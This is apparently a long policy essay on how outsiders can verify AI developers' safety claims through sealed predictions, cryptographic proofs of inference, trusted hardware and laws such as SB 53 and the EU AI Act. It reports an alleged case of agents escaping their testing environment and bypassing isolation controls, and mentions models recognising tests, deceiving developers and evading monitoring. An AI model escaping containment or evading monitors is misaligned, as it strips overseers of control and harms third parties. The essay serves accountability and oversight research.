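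Medicine has long faced this problem. Researchers register a clinical trial before it starts and name its primary outcome, the main result by which they will judge the treatment. Sometimes they publish a different primary outcome, which is called outcome switching. *Transparency and reporting characteristics of COVID-19 randomized controlled trials* found switching in 104 of 212 trials, and only 16 of the 104 reports gave a reason. *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome* found that trials with a changed outcome reported larger effects, though a switch can have a legitimate reason.

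These plans were public, so anyone could have spotted the changes. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks, spending between one and seven hours on each. In 58 of the 67 trials, the published outcomes did not properly match the registered ones. The team sent the journals a letter about each of the 58, and the journals published 23. All five journals had endorsed guidelines that require researchers to declare such changes.

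Someone has to enforce sealed predictions by comparing each one with the result and publishing the comparison, even if it is embarrassing. When an AI developer makes the predictions, people outside the company should do both jobs.

### What AI developers have sealed so far

OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 described a well-known forecast, though of performance, not safety. The company had used much smaller models to predict GPT-4's final loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, and the forecast was very accurate. OpenAI wrote that it had made the forecast shortly after training began, but it published the forecast and the result together, so readers had to trust that the forecast came first. OpenAI could have shown this by publishing a hash of the forecast on the first day of training.

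Anthropic has used hashes on a much larger scale, for flaws in other people's software. In April 2026 it announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws. More than 99 percent of them still had no fix, so publishing the details would have helped attackers. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) instead published 15 hashes of reports and attack programs. They promised to reveal each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's makers. They warned that a hash proves nothing about the contents of the files, which "could be empty".

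Anthropic later opened a public ledger of such hashes, and security researchers soon began to check whether the company was revealing its findings on schedule. About three weeks after the launch, Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* counted ten findings that had passed the company's 90-day limit without being revealed. The company's policy allows extensions, so these delays may not have violated it. Garrity could count the findings only because the ledger showed that they existed, which is a good argument for a public register.

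By 2 November the ledger held 7,349 hashes, according to Anthropic (2026). The company never removes a hash, so readers can see how many findings it has committed to. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains how to check an opened entry and lists what goes into each hash. The list does not include a separate random string. Leaving one out is probably safe for a long technical report, which nobody could guess word for word, but it would not be safe for a one-line prediction about a safety test.

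Two other features would have to change before a developer could use such a ledger for safety milestones. The "date committed" comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day it computed the hash. Under that rule, a developer could write a prediction in October and date it January, so readers should rely only on the date the hash became public. Anthropic can also withdraw an entry before revealing it, and readers then see that it withdrew something but not what. That is reasonable for a bug report that turns out to duplicate another, but a developer could use the same rule to hide every failed prediction.

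Software flaws are also much easier to confirm than safety milestones. Once Anthropic reveals a flaw, any competent programmer can follow the instructions and see whether the program crashes. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of its findings by November and confirmed 94 percent of them. But when a developer reveals that it predicted a 95 percent detection rate, outsiders cannot rerun the test unless they have the monitor, the coding model and the 500 attempts.

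No AI company appears to have an established practice of sealing safety milestones, though a developer may have done it quietly. Some recent proposals come close. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a suggested format for reporting AI tests, asks whether a test's designers published a plan, or an equivalent with a reliable date, before they finished building the test. It also asks whether the plan said what the test would measure and how the designers would choose the tasks. A developer could answer both questions with a sealed plan if it later opened the plan.

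### A protocol for safety milestones

If a developer can publish a milestone, it should, because outsiders can then criticise the wording while there is still time to fix it. Sealing is useful when publishing the milestone would reveal an unreleased model, a weakness that attackers could exploit or a date that would help rivals. The protocol below would work for the sabotage monitor and uses only existing tools.

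In January, the developer writes down which versions of the monitor and the coding model it will test, who will write the 500 attempts, how quickly the monitor must react and what share it must catch. It adds a deadline and the probability that it will meet the target by then, say 80 percent. Naming the version as "whichever one our staff are using on 1 September" would stop the developer from testing an old checkpoint. The developer formally attests that it has not already run the test.

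An outside checker then reads the prediction under a confidentiality agreement and rejects it if it is too vague to score. This check needs far less time and access than a full audit. The developer publishes the hash in a numbered register, along with the prediction's general subject and the date it will be opened, and deposits the text and the random string with a trustee. The developer may seal no more than ten predictions a year and may not withdraw any of them.

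The test also needs sealing. If the developer's own staff write the attempts, they could pick easy ones in August, after seeing what the monitor is good at. It would be better for an outside team to write them in the spring, publish a hash of the whole set and keep it from the developer until September. The developer then could not train the monitor on those attempts, and anyone could use the hash to detect later changes to the set.

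In September, the checker runs the test, or at least watches it and takes a copy of the original logs. This step takes the most resources, but a sealed prediction can't replace it. If the developer runs the test alone, readers will have only its word that it met the milestone, even though the sealed prediction shows what it promised.

On 1 October, the trustee opens every prediction that is due and publishes it with the checker's result and the developer's score. The developer may explain a failure but cannot delay publication. Some details may be too dangerous to publish then, so the developer should seal the prediction in two parts with separate hashes. The first part contains the target, the deadline and the probability, and the trustee always opens it on time. The second contains the technical details, which the trustee can show to the checker and keep from the public for longer.

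This would be a lot of work for a company that has never sealed anything. An easier first step would be for METR to publish a hash of its unredacted November report now, with Anthropic's permission, and give a copy to a trustee who would open it on an agreed date. Readers would still have to rely on METR until then, but both they and Anthropic would know that readers could eventually compare Anthropic's redacted forecasts with what happened.

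## Can cryptography or secure hardware prove a result about a secret model?

A developer can prove what it promised by opening a sealed prediction, but readers still need a reason to believe the score it announces. Suppose it claims that its secret model gave dangerous help in reply to only 2 percent of the prompts in a secret safety test, or 20 of 1,000. Normally, readers have to trust the developer or a checker for that number. With a cryptographic proof or a sealed processor, the developer can show that a particular model got that score on a particular test without publishing the model or, if necessary, the test.

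### How to prove a calculation without revealing it

A language model produces a reply through a very long calculation with its weights, the billions of numbers adjusted during training. A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical proof that shows a statement about a secret is true without revealing anything else about the secret. Here the secret is the weights, and the statement is that they turn a certain prompt into a certain reply.

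Checking such a proof can take much less work than repeating the calculation, because random checks are very good at catching arithmetic errors. Most of the work in running a model is multiplying large tables of numbers. Suppose someone claims that multiplying tables A and B gives C, where each table has 10,000 rows and columns. Redoing the multiplication takes about a trillion steps. A checker can instead pick a random column r of zeros and ones and test whether A × (B × r) equals C × r, which takes about 300 million steps. If C is wrong anywhere, each test has at least a 50% chance of catching the error, and the chance that 30 tests with fresh random columns all miss it is less than one in a billion. Zero-knowledge systems use more elaborate checks on numbers that stay hidden.

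South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, applied this to whole tests. (A zkSNARK is a short zero-knowledge proof that the two sides can use without exchanging messages.) Their method has five steps:

1. The developer converts its model into a fixed list of operations and publishes a hash of the weights, which commits it to them without revealing them.
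2. It runs the model on the test in the ordinary way and saves every input and output.
3. For each pair, it produces a proof that weights matching the hash turn this input into this output.
4. It either publishes all the proofs together or combines them into one proof that reveals only the overall score.
5. Readers check the result with a small public key.

If the developer publishes every output in step 4, readers can look for patterns, but rivals can use the outputs to train a copycat model. If it publishes only the score, readers might never learn that all 20 failures came from the 50 prompts about biological weapons, a failure rate of 40 percent on that subject.

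In 2024 the method was far too slow for a frontier model. South and colleagues reported times for language models with up to 250,000 parameters (adjustable numbers). For the largest, each proof took 2,781 seconds and covered a single token (a word or part of a word). At that rate, proving 1,000 one-token answers one after another would have taken 32 days. Checking each proof took less than three seconds.

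### FlashProve and the falling cost of proofs

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2026) presents FlashProve, a much faster system for provable inference, or proving which model produced a given reply. Anthropic developed the prototype with researchers from EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare, and tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Maverick has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion for each token, and FlashProve saves a lot of work by proving only the part of the calculation that uses those 17 billion.

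The provider first spends about 39 minutes committing to the weights, and that commitment covers roughly 16 million requests. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that one H100, a common AI chip, can then prove about 110 tokens per second. The proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in about 17 seconds. At these speeds, a developer could prove 1,000 requests of this size on one chip in just over two and a half hours, and a reader could check them all in under five hours.

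That is fast enough for a test of short questions and answers. But FlashProve can handle at most 1,024 tokens in one request, according to Razzaq (2026), *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*. That is about 750 English words for the prompt and reply together. The AI agents in the UK institute's network test worked for many hours, so no proof of this size could cover what they did. In August, a start-up called Attestable announced a system with a limit of about 16,000 tokens, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, though the company described its speed measurements as alpha results.

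Proving a reply with FlashProve takes about 72 times as much GPU time as producing it, and 94 times at the heaviest load Anthropic tested. A developer could easily spare that much compute for a safety test it runs once, but not for every reply to every customer. However, the compute needed is falling quickly. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a meeting on AI verification, calls real-time proofs for frontier models increasingly plausible in the coming years.

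FlashProve's code is public, so outsiders can use it without trusting Anthropic, though they still have to trust that the code is correct. The team used Lean, a program for checking mathematical proofs, to show that the protocol is sound. It also wrote a slow verifier in Lean, which agreed with the fast one on every test proof. But the team does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match, and it has not formally checked the prover, the program that creates the proofs.

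A flaw in the verifier could cause it to accept a false proof, and a flaw in the prover could leak the weights. A leak was not a concern in Anthropic's tests because Maverick's weights are already public. A company with secret weights would want someone to examine the prover very carefully before using it.

Another approach reduces the computation needed by checking random parts of a calculation instead of proving all of it. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026), the provider commits to a record of every step, then reveals a few entries that the checker picks at random. On models including the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, this cut proving times from minutes to milliseconds. But a small sample can miss a small change, and a developer would need to know how much the checker could learn about its model from the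 revealed entries.

### How sealed hardware runs a secret test

A trusted execution environment is a sealed area of a processor that runs known code on secret data and signs a record that it did so. Its memory is encrypted, so even the computer's owner should not be able to read or alter what happens inside. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to run safety tests in one.

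The sealed area starts up with public software and creates an encryption key. The hardware signs a certificate that identifies the software and the key. The developer and the auditor check this certificate, then encrypt the model and the test so that only the sealed area can decrypt them. The sealed area runs the test, releases a single overall result and signs a record that links the result to hashes of the model and the test. The record then goes into a public log.

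Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's cloud and used it to run an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 500 prompts from each of three standard tests. It produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on an ordinary GPU. The paper puts the cost at 21.7 times that of a GPU, but judging by the prices it lists, that figure seems to be for an ordinary processor without the sealed area. With the sealed area, 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, about 48 times the 12 cents they cost on a GPU. Most of the slowdown came from not using a GPU, and the researchers expected a version with sealed GPUs to cost perhaps five times as much as running the model normally.

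They also had to compress the model to fit it into memory, which changed the results. On one test, the compressed model gave toxic replies in 2.4 percent of cases, compared with 2.6 percent for the uncompressed model. The sealed area can compress the model itself and sign a record linking the two versions, but that record doesn't show that they behave alike. A developer should therefore test the version people will use.

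| | Zero-knowledge proof | Trusted execution environment |
|---|---|---|
| What readers have to trust | The mathematics and the software that checks the proof | The hardware maker and the code inside |
| Extra cost | 72 to 94 times the GPU time with FlashProve | About 48 times in the 2025 prototype, perhaps 5 times with sealed GPUs |
| Long tasks and complicated scoring | Difficult, because the proof must cover every step | Easier, because the hardware runs ordinary code |
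| Who need not see the test | The public | The public and the developer |

The last row shows the most important difference for outside evaluators. To create a zero-knowledge proof, the developer has to run the model on the prompts, so the developer sees them. A trusted execution environment can hide the prompts from the developer and the model from the evaluator.

### When the hardware itself is the weak point

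Researchers have found weaknesses in several kinds of trusted execution environment. Some attacks expose secrets through the way a processor behaves, and others interfere with its memory. A successful attack could leak the model or the test, and a serious one could let someone forge a signed record.

Companies usually rent sealed hardware to protect their data from the machine's owner. In a safety test, the owner may be the developer, which has the most to gain from a false result and can keep the machine for as long as an attack takes. An evaluator should therefore insist on hardware in a data centre that doesn't belong to the developer.

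Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on hardware from different makers. This makes forgery harder but leaks more likely. If an attacker has a 5 percent chance of breaking each of three systems, and the chances are independent, the attacker could forge all three records only about once in 8,000 cases. But the chance of breaking at least one system, which is enough to steal the model, is 14 percent.

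Even intact hardware only certifies which code is running, so somebody still has to read the code to check that it does nothing else with the data. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, describes a recent campaign in which the security researcher HD Moore put fake secrets in prompts to AI providers and watched for anyone using them. OpenRouter, a service that passes prompts on to many providers, then disconnected three of them. One was apparently Phala, which runs models only in trusted execution environments. Three providers is a very small sample, but the case suggests that customers may have reason to worry about their data even when a provider uses secure hardware.

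### Tests in which both sides keep secrets

Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) write in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* that developers restrict access because they worry about security, which leaves outside evaluators without the information they need for testing. The paper comes from the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, and Google supported the work.

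Evaluators also need to keep their prompts secret, because a developer that sees them can train its next model to answer them well, and prompts about weapons may themselves be dangerous. *Position* (2025), a paper on outside evaluation of secret models, argues that effective testing requires privacy for both sides and that existing methods have particularly neglected evaluators' privacy. This seems right, because an institute that has to show a company its best questions may soon need to replace them.

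OpenMined, a non-profit that builds software for working with private data, has tried to solve this with sealed hardware. Its *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes an early pilot with staff from Anthropic and the UK institute. The institute supplied biology questions, and Anthropic supplied an open-source model in place of its own. The pilot could therefore show that the software worked, but not that a company would trust it with a valuable model.

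Google took that step in 2026. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes a test with unpublished prompts from Singapore's AI safety institute and MLCommons, an organisation that develops AI benchmarks. In a double-blind evaluation of this kind, the evaluator does not see the model's weights and the developer does not see the prompts. Google DeepMind (2026) wrote that contracts and promises not to log prompts had long kept outside tests confidential, and called the addition of technical safeguards a major step forward. Such safeguards are a better basis for confidence than a promise not to look, because readers can't check whether a company has kept its promise.

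NIST, an American government agency, is working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both developers and owners of sensitive data, and plans to use the findings in voluntary standards. A government institute could eventually test a model with classified questions without showing them to the company.

This secrecy prevents an evaluator who receives only a score from noticing strange replies or scoring errors. In METR's work at Anthropic, follow-up questions revealed a mistake that a summary had hidden. An evaluator should therefore rehearse the test on a public model and read all the replies. It should also ask the developer to let a few people read a random sample of the secret model's replies in confidence.

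### What a proved 2 percent leaves open

Even if the developer proves that its model failed 20 of the 1,000 prompts, and the software and hardware worked perfectly, the test may have been as easy as the crude sabotage attempts in the invented milestone. The developer may also have trained the model on the prompts. South and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could train a model to do well on a particular test and then honestly serve that model. They write that a proof is "only as useful as the evaluation itself".

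A commitment can prevent training on the test if the developer publishes the hash of its weights before seeing the prompts. But no commitment can show that the prompts represent the dangers that matter. Someone with relevant expertise has to read them, and if the test is secret, everyone else has to rely on that person's judgment.

With 1,000 replies to grade, developers usually have another AI model decide which ones count as failures. If that model misses half of the dangerous replies, the real failure rate is 4 percent, and the developer has proved only how many its grader caught. Including the grader in the proof can show that the developer did not tamper with the scoring, but humans still need to mark a sample to measure the grader's accuracy. A proof also cannot rule out evaluation awareness, because a model that behaves well only because it recognises the test still produces genuine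 replies.

The developer might also test one model and serve another. South and colleagues compare this to the Volkswagen emissions scandal. In their example, a company reports the results of a model trained to be safe, then gives customers a version without that training because it performs better. To catch this, customers could save replies and later demand proof that the replies came from the committed weights. If the developer used a different model for 1 percent of its replies, 300 random challenges would have a 95 percent chance of catching at least one. Proving one reply in a thousand with FlashProve would add about 7 percent to the GPU time for serving customers.

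A deployed model can have the same weights as the tested one and still behave differently. The developer can give the model hidden instructions to be especially cautious during the test and remove them afterwards, or run the test with a filter that customers never get. It therefore has to commit to the instructions and filters as well as the weights. If only the developer's staff use a model, customers receive no replies to challenge, but an embedded evaluator could challenge replies for them.

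The developer may also have left out worse results. Suppose it tested five checkpoints in turn, which failed 9, 8, 8, 7 and 2 percent of the prompts, and published a proof only for the last. A reader who saw all five results would ask why the failure rate dropped so much between the fourth and the fifth. The developer may have fixed a real problem, or it may have trained the model on the test prompts.

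The developer could also repeat the test until it got a good result by chance, because most models choose their words partly at random. A model with a 3 percent chance of failing each prompt has only about a 3 percent chance of failing 20 or fewer out of 1,000. If the developer runs the test 50 times, it has about an 80 percent chance of getting at least one such result. An outsider can prevent this by choosing the random numbers after the developer has committed to the model.

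A public log could deal with most selective reporting. The developer would log a hash of every checkpoint when saving it and every test when starting it, so that readers could ask about missing results. But the log would show only what the developer put in it, so someone would have to account for all of the developer's computing power to rule out secret training runs. Proofs of inference could help with this, because a chip that is provably busy processing customers' requests cannot also be training a hidden model. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, concludes in the overview *Recent work on AI workload verification* that the technical tools for this kind of verification are not ready to deploy.

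Even if all of this worked, people would still have to decide whether 2 percent was low enough. It might be if the failures are rude answers to harmless questions, but it probably isn't if the model can help make a biological weapon, because an attacker can ask again. If each attempt has an independent 2 percent chance of success, someone who tries 50 times has a 64 percent chance of getting dangerous help.

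### How proofs affect the five conditions

Proofs and sealed hardware help most in showing that evidence is authentic, the condition outside reviewers find hardest to check. In the invented milestone, a proof based on the monitor's actual outputs would have shown the true score, even if someone had relabelled the table of results. METR could have used such evidence in November, when it had to rely on Anthropic's scores for models it could not run. If Anthropic ran a few benchmarks on those models in sealed hardware outside its control, readers could be much more confident that the scores were real.

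These methods also make it easier to confirm that the checker examined the right system. Checkpoints from July and September have different hashes, so the developer could not pass one off as the other. Pogorelec points out that outside evaluators currently cannot confirm that the model they tested is the one the company serves. FlashProve could let them do so, at least for short replies.

Neither method ensures that the evidence is complete. A developer that ran the monitor's test four times could still choose to prove only the best result. The proof might even make this selective reporting more persuasive, since readers would know that the score was genuine.

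Conclusions drawn from the score are also no sounder than before. An expert who read the sabotage attempts could point out that most were crude, but fewer people get to read them when both sides of the test keep secrets.

A proof that anyone can check makes it hard for a developer to misreport the score, but it also makes it easy to exaggerate what the score means. The developer could truthfully announce that it had mathematically proved its safety result, and many readers would think it had proved that its model was safe.

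## What makes a false safety claim costly to the developer?

A developer can exaggerate what a proved score means, and most safety claims come with no proof. But a claim that nobody can check today may still deserve some trust if a lie would probably be discovered later and hurt the developer more than it helped.

### When a lie does not pay

A developer can expect to lose more than it gains by lying when *p* × *C* > *G*, where *p* is the chance that someone exposes the lie and punishes it, *C* is the developer's loss from the punishment, and *G* is its gain from the false claim.

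Suppose the developer in the invented milestone has revenue of $10 billion a year. Its monitor caught only 82 percent of sabotage attempts, but announcing 96 percent would win it a contract worth $20 million in profit. The lie has a 40 percent chance of being discovered, and a prosecutor would then have a 50 percent chance of proving it, so *p* is 20 percent. A fine of $1 million would have an expected cost of $200,000, a hundredth of the gain. The fine would have to exceed $100 million for its expected cost to outweigh the profit from lying.

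The developer may also lose customers, who can leave before a court rules. If exposure alone cost it $150 million in business, the expected loss would be $60 million, three times what it gained by lying. A law with small fines can therefore still deter lies if it makes exposure more likely.

Deterrence also gives readers more reason to believe a claim. Suppose 1,000 developers promise a milestone and 700 meet it. If the other 300 all lie, every developer announces success, and readers learn nothing from an announcement because the chance that it is true is still 70 percent. If fear of punishment keeps 200 of those 300 honest, 700 of the 800 announcements are true, and readers can be about 88 percent confident in each.

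### The laws in California, New York and the European Union

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025), a law on frontier AI, has been in force since January 2026. It bars developers that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as an unsupervised cyberattack. Developers with revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework, follow it and tell the truth about whether they are following it.

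The ban appears to cover lies told to a reviewer in confidence, because it is not limited to public statements. A false answer to a question about catastrophic risk, like those on METR's 2025 checklist for Anthropic, could now break the law, so reviewers have good reason to ask such questions.

SB 53 lets developers redact the documents it requires them to publish, for reasons that include trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety. They must describe and justify each redaction, as far as secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted text for five years. An investigator could later compare the two versions, so a developer that hid a failed test as a "trade secret" would be preserving evidence against itself. However, the developer holds the unredacted text and could alter it. If it also had to file a hash of that text with the state, an investigator could detect any change.

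New York's RAISE Act is similar but takes effect only on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the final version cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their earlier size, which leaves $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* lists a further penalty of $1,000 a day for failing to file a required disclosure, which is negligible for a company with billions in revenue.

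The more promising part of New York's law is a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which can write detailed rules. Davis Polk, another law firm, says the office will share enforcement with the state's attorney general. Large developers will pay a levy to cover the department's costs, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. The companies under inspection would help pay for the work without choosing who does it, as in Gujarat's pollution audits. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes that Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law.

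The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce those models' systemic risks. In 2025, most leading developers signed a voluntary code of practice that sets out how to comply, though Meta declined. Signatories give a report on each model's risks and safeguards to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, normally by the time they release the model. They may redact this report only where national security law requires it. The Commission can also demand more documents and test the model itself.

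| | What the regulator receives | What the public can read | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Regular summaries of risks from internal use; reports of critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days | The safety framework and, for each new model, a summary of the risk assessment, with redactions | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | A statement of who owns and runs the company; incident reports within 72 hours | Information about the developer's safety protocols | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
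| EU, AI Act and code of practice | The full risk report for each model; serious incident reports; more documents on request | Summaries, where these are needed to assess or reduce systemic risks | 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

For the developer in the example, 3 percent of turnover is $300 million. If it repeated its false figure to the Commission and had a 20 percent chance of paying the full fine, the expected cost would be $60 million, enough to deter the lie. A fine a quarter as large would not be enough. Even if exposure were certain, California's maximum penalty would deter this lie only if a court counted at least 20 violations. Before passing the bill, the legislature lowered a maximum penalty of $10 million and exempted false statements that a developer made reasonably and in good faith, according to an analysis by the California State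 Assembly.

California can punish developers for lying to anyone, but it routinely receives little of the evidence that would expose a lie. The AI Office receives much more, but the public has to trust it to read the reports carefully and act on them.

### What Anthropic owes its investors

Since Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, its statements have also been subject to the American securities laws that already applied to Meta and to Google's parent company. The rules are strictest for the registration statement, the document a company files before it first sells shares to the public. If that document contains a materially false statement or a misleading omission, buyers can recover their losses without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Someone who bought a share at $80 and sold it at $50 could claim up to $30. Investors suing over a later statement, such as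 a new risk report, generally have to prove that the company misled them knowingly or recklessly.

Liability to investors can make it expensive to hide a problem. In 2018, Google discovered that a flaw in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' private data. It did not tell the public, and its parent company, Alphabet, reported no material change in the risks it faced. The Wall Street Journal revealed the flaw that October, and investors sued. Alphabet settled in 2024 for $350 million, whereas the maximum fine for one violation of SB 53 is $1 million.

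Anthropic revised its registration statement twice in two weeks, each time making its warning about accelerating research more definite. Fear of liability probably contributed, although METR's report came out in the same period and gave Anthropic another reason to be frank.

Securities law also encourages companies to warn about as many risks as they can. Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* reports that Anthropic's filing has more than 90 pages of risk disclosures. SecurityWeek's *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (2026) reports that one of them warns that Anthropic's models could develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. Such warnings protect Anthropic from the charge that it hid a danger, but readers cannot use them to tell whether a particular safeguard works. And investors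 can recover money only if a false claim affected the value of their shares, which many false safety claims would not.

### California's case against OpenAI

The most important enforcement action so far began on 16 November 2026, when California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public by claiming to test its experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. It also alleges that the company ignored or missed signs, in the weeks before the attack, that its agents had escaped their testing environment. OpenAI says it did not learn of the attack until Hugging Face told it days later.

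OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If these figures are right, the public knew about no more than a third of the incidents. Bonta had served a subpoena on OpenAI in September, so the case shows that legal demands can uncover facts that a developer has not disclosed voluntarily.

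A company can also resist subpoenas. The complaint accuses OpenAI of answering them with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. No court has yet ruled on these allegations. In August, OpenAI had acknowledged that its models bypassed the controls meant to isolate them, and said it was tightening internet access and adding monitoring.

Bonta sued under California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance rather than SB 53. One possible reason is that SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. A loss of control counts if it causes death or bodily injury, and the Hugging Face attack caused neither. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can also count, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI could therefore argue that it had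 no duty to report most of the 80 incidents. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report on putting SB 53 into practice, concludes that California must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

The unfair competition law allows penalties of $2,500 per violation for each of the two OpenAI entities that Bonta sued. If the court counted 80 violations, the total would be $400,000. But California courts can count each misleading communication as a violation, and there may be hundreds of thousands of them. In 2022, an appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic implants, at $1,250 per violation. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits it made from the alleged violations.

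No regulator appears to have fined a developer for a false safety claim under SB 53 or the AI Act yet. But *Rob Bonta* (Cheng, 2026) quotes California's attorney general as saying his team is "looking very closely" at OpenAI and Anthropic. That scrutiny may make other developers more careful.

### Can liability make developers say less?

The LessWrong forum post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* argues that the law gives companies a reason to avoid discussing catastrophic risk in interviews and on their websites, because they can't make false statements about it if they say nothing.

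This worry became more plausible in November, when four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX to stop what they call unfair business practices. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies heavily on the companies' own warnings, including Anthropic's statement to investors that the harm from an AI catastrophe might be too great for the entire insurance industry to cover. A company lawyer who read the complaint could reasonably advise executives to talk less about danger.

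SB 53 partly prevents this by requiring large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results, so they can't omit the subject, though they can write about it vaguely. The good-faith exception makes some lies harder to punish, but it also protects a developer whose honest estimate turns out to be wrong. Without it, developers would have a strong reason to publish no estimates. The LessWrong post's objection is therefore much stronger for voluntary remarks than for legally required reports.

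### Proposals before Congress

Federal law could make a false safety claim much more likely to be exposed. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, describes three proposals that have not become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. All three would leave stronger state laws in place.

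The SAFE AI Act would do the most to expose false claims because it would place government evaluators inside AI companies. A company that disliked a report could not end the arrangement, as Anthropic could with METR. Lying to these evaluators would also be riskier than lying to METR, since knowingly making a materially false statement to a federal agency is already a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. The threat of prison might deter executives who would be willing to let their company pay a fine.

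The bill would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. But it is only a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. It would not solve the shortage of qualified evaluators, and the public would still depend on the government to publish the evaluators' findings.

The other two proposals are Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act. Schiff's bill would require government approval before a company released an advanced model, so the company would have to convince officials of its safety claims. It would be less useful for checking claims about models a company uses only internally. Trahan's bill sets no binding federal safety standards.

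### What employees can reveal, and to whom

Most lies about safety would require several employees to stay silent. Suppose 50 people know that the monitor missed its target, and each has an independent 1 percent chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does is about 39 percent. If fear halves each person's chance, that falls to 22 percent. If only five people know, it is about 5 percent even at the original 1 percent each. Real employees influence each other, so these figures are only illustrative, but they show why a company's treatment of its staff affects how far outsiders can trust its claims.

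SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a violation of the law or a specific and substantial catastrophic danger, or use a contract to stop them from doing so. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to a dismissal, the developer must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and update the person who made the report each month on the investigation. Other employees have some protection under California's general whistleblower law.

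Employees may obey confidentiality agreements even when they are unenforceable. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. It stopped after journalists exposed the practice. An employee who has signed a similar agreement may not know that they can still legally report to the attorney general, which is probably why SB 53 requires developers to tell the employees it covers about their rights.

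SB 53 does not protect an employee who reports to METR, Apollo or a journalist. Embedded evaluators aren't employees, so it does not protect them from retaliation either. This is a serious gap, because an employee is much more likely to mention a doubtful test result to an evaluator in the same office than to contact a prosecutor. Most doubts are also too small or uncertain to count as a violation or a catastrophic danger.

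### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers around the start of October 2026. The company told reporters that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI described a pattern of violations but did not publicly link the dismissals to METR. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI later called the dismissals a response to a "breach of trust" and denied that they were about safety concerns or speaking out.

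The researchers give a different account in each case. Tomek Korbak, OpenAI's technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation, says the company told him verbally that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job", he wrote. Mikita Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring. Korbak and colleagues say in their joint letter that Balesni had discussed this work with board members and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

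OpenAI told Jasmine Wang the reason was that she had opened an executive's email. That reason did not involve outside evaluators. Wang says the company had given her access for recruiting and that she had asked it to remove that access. According to the letter, she opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes. All three deny leaking information about OpenAI's less monitorable models to the press.

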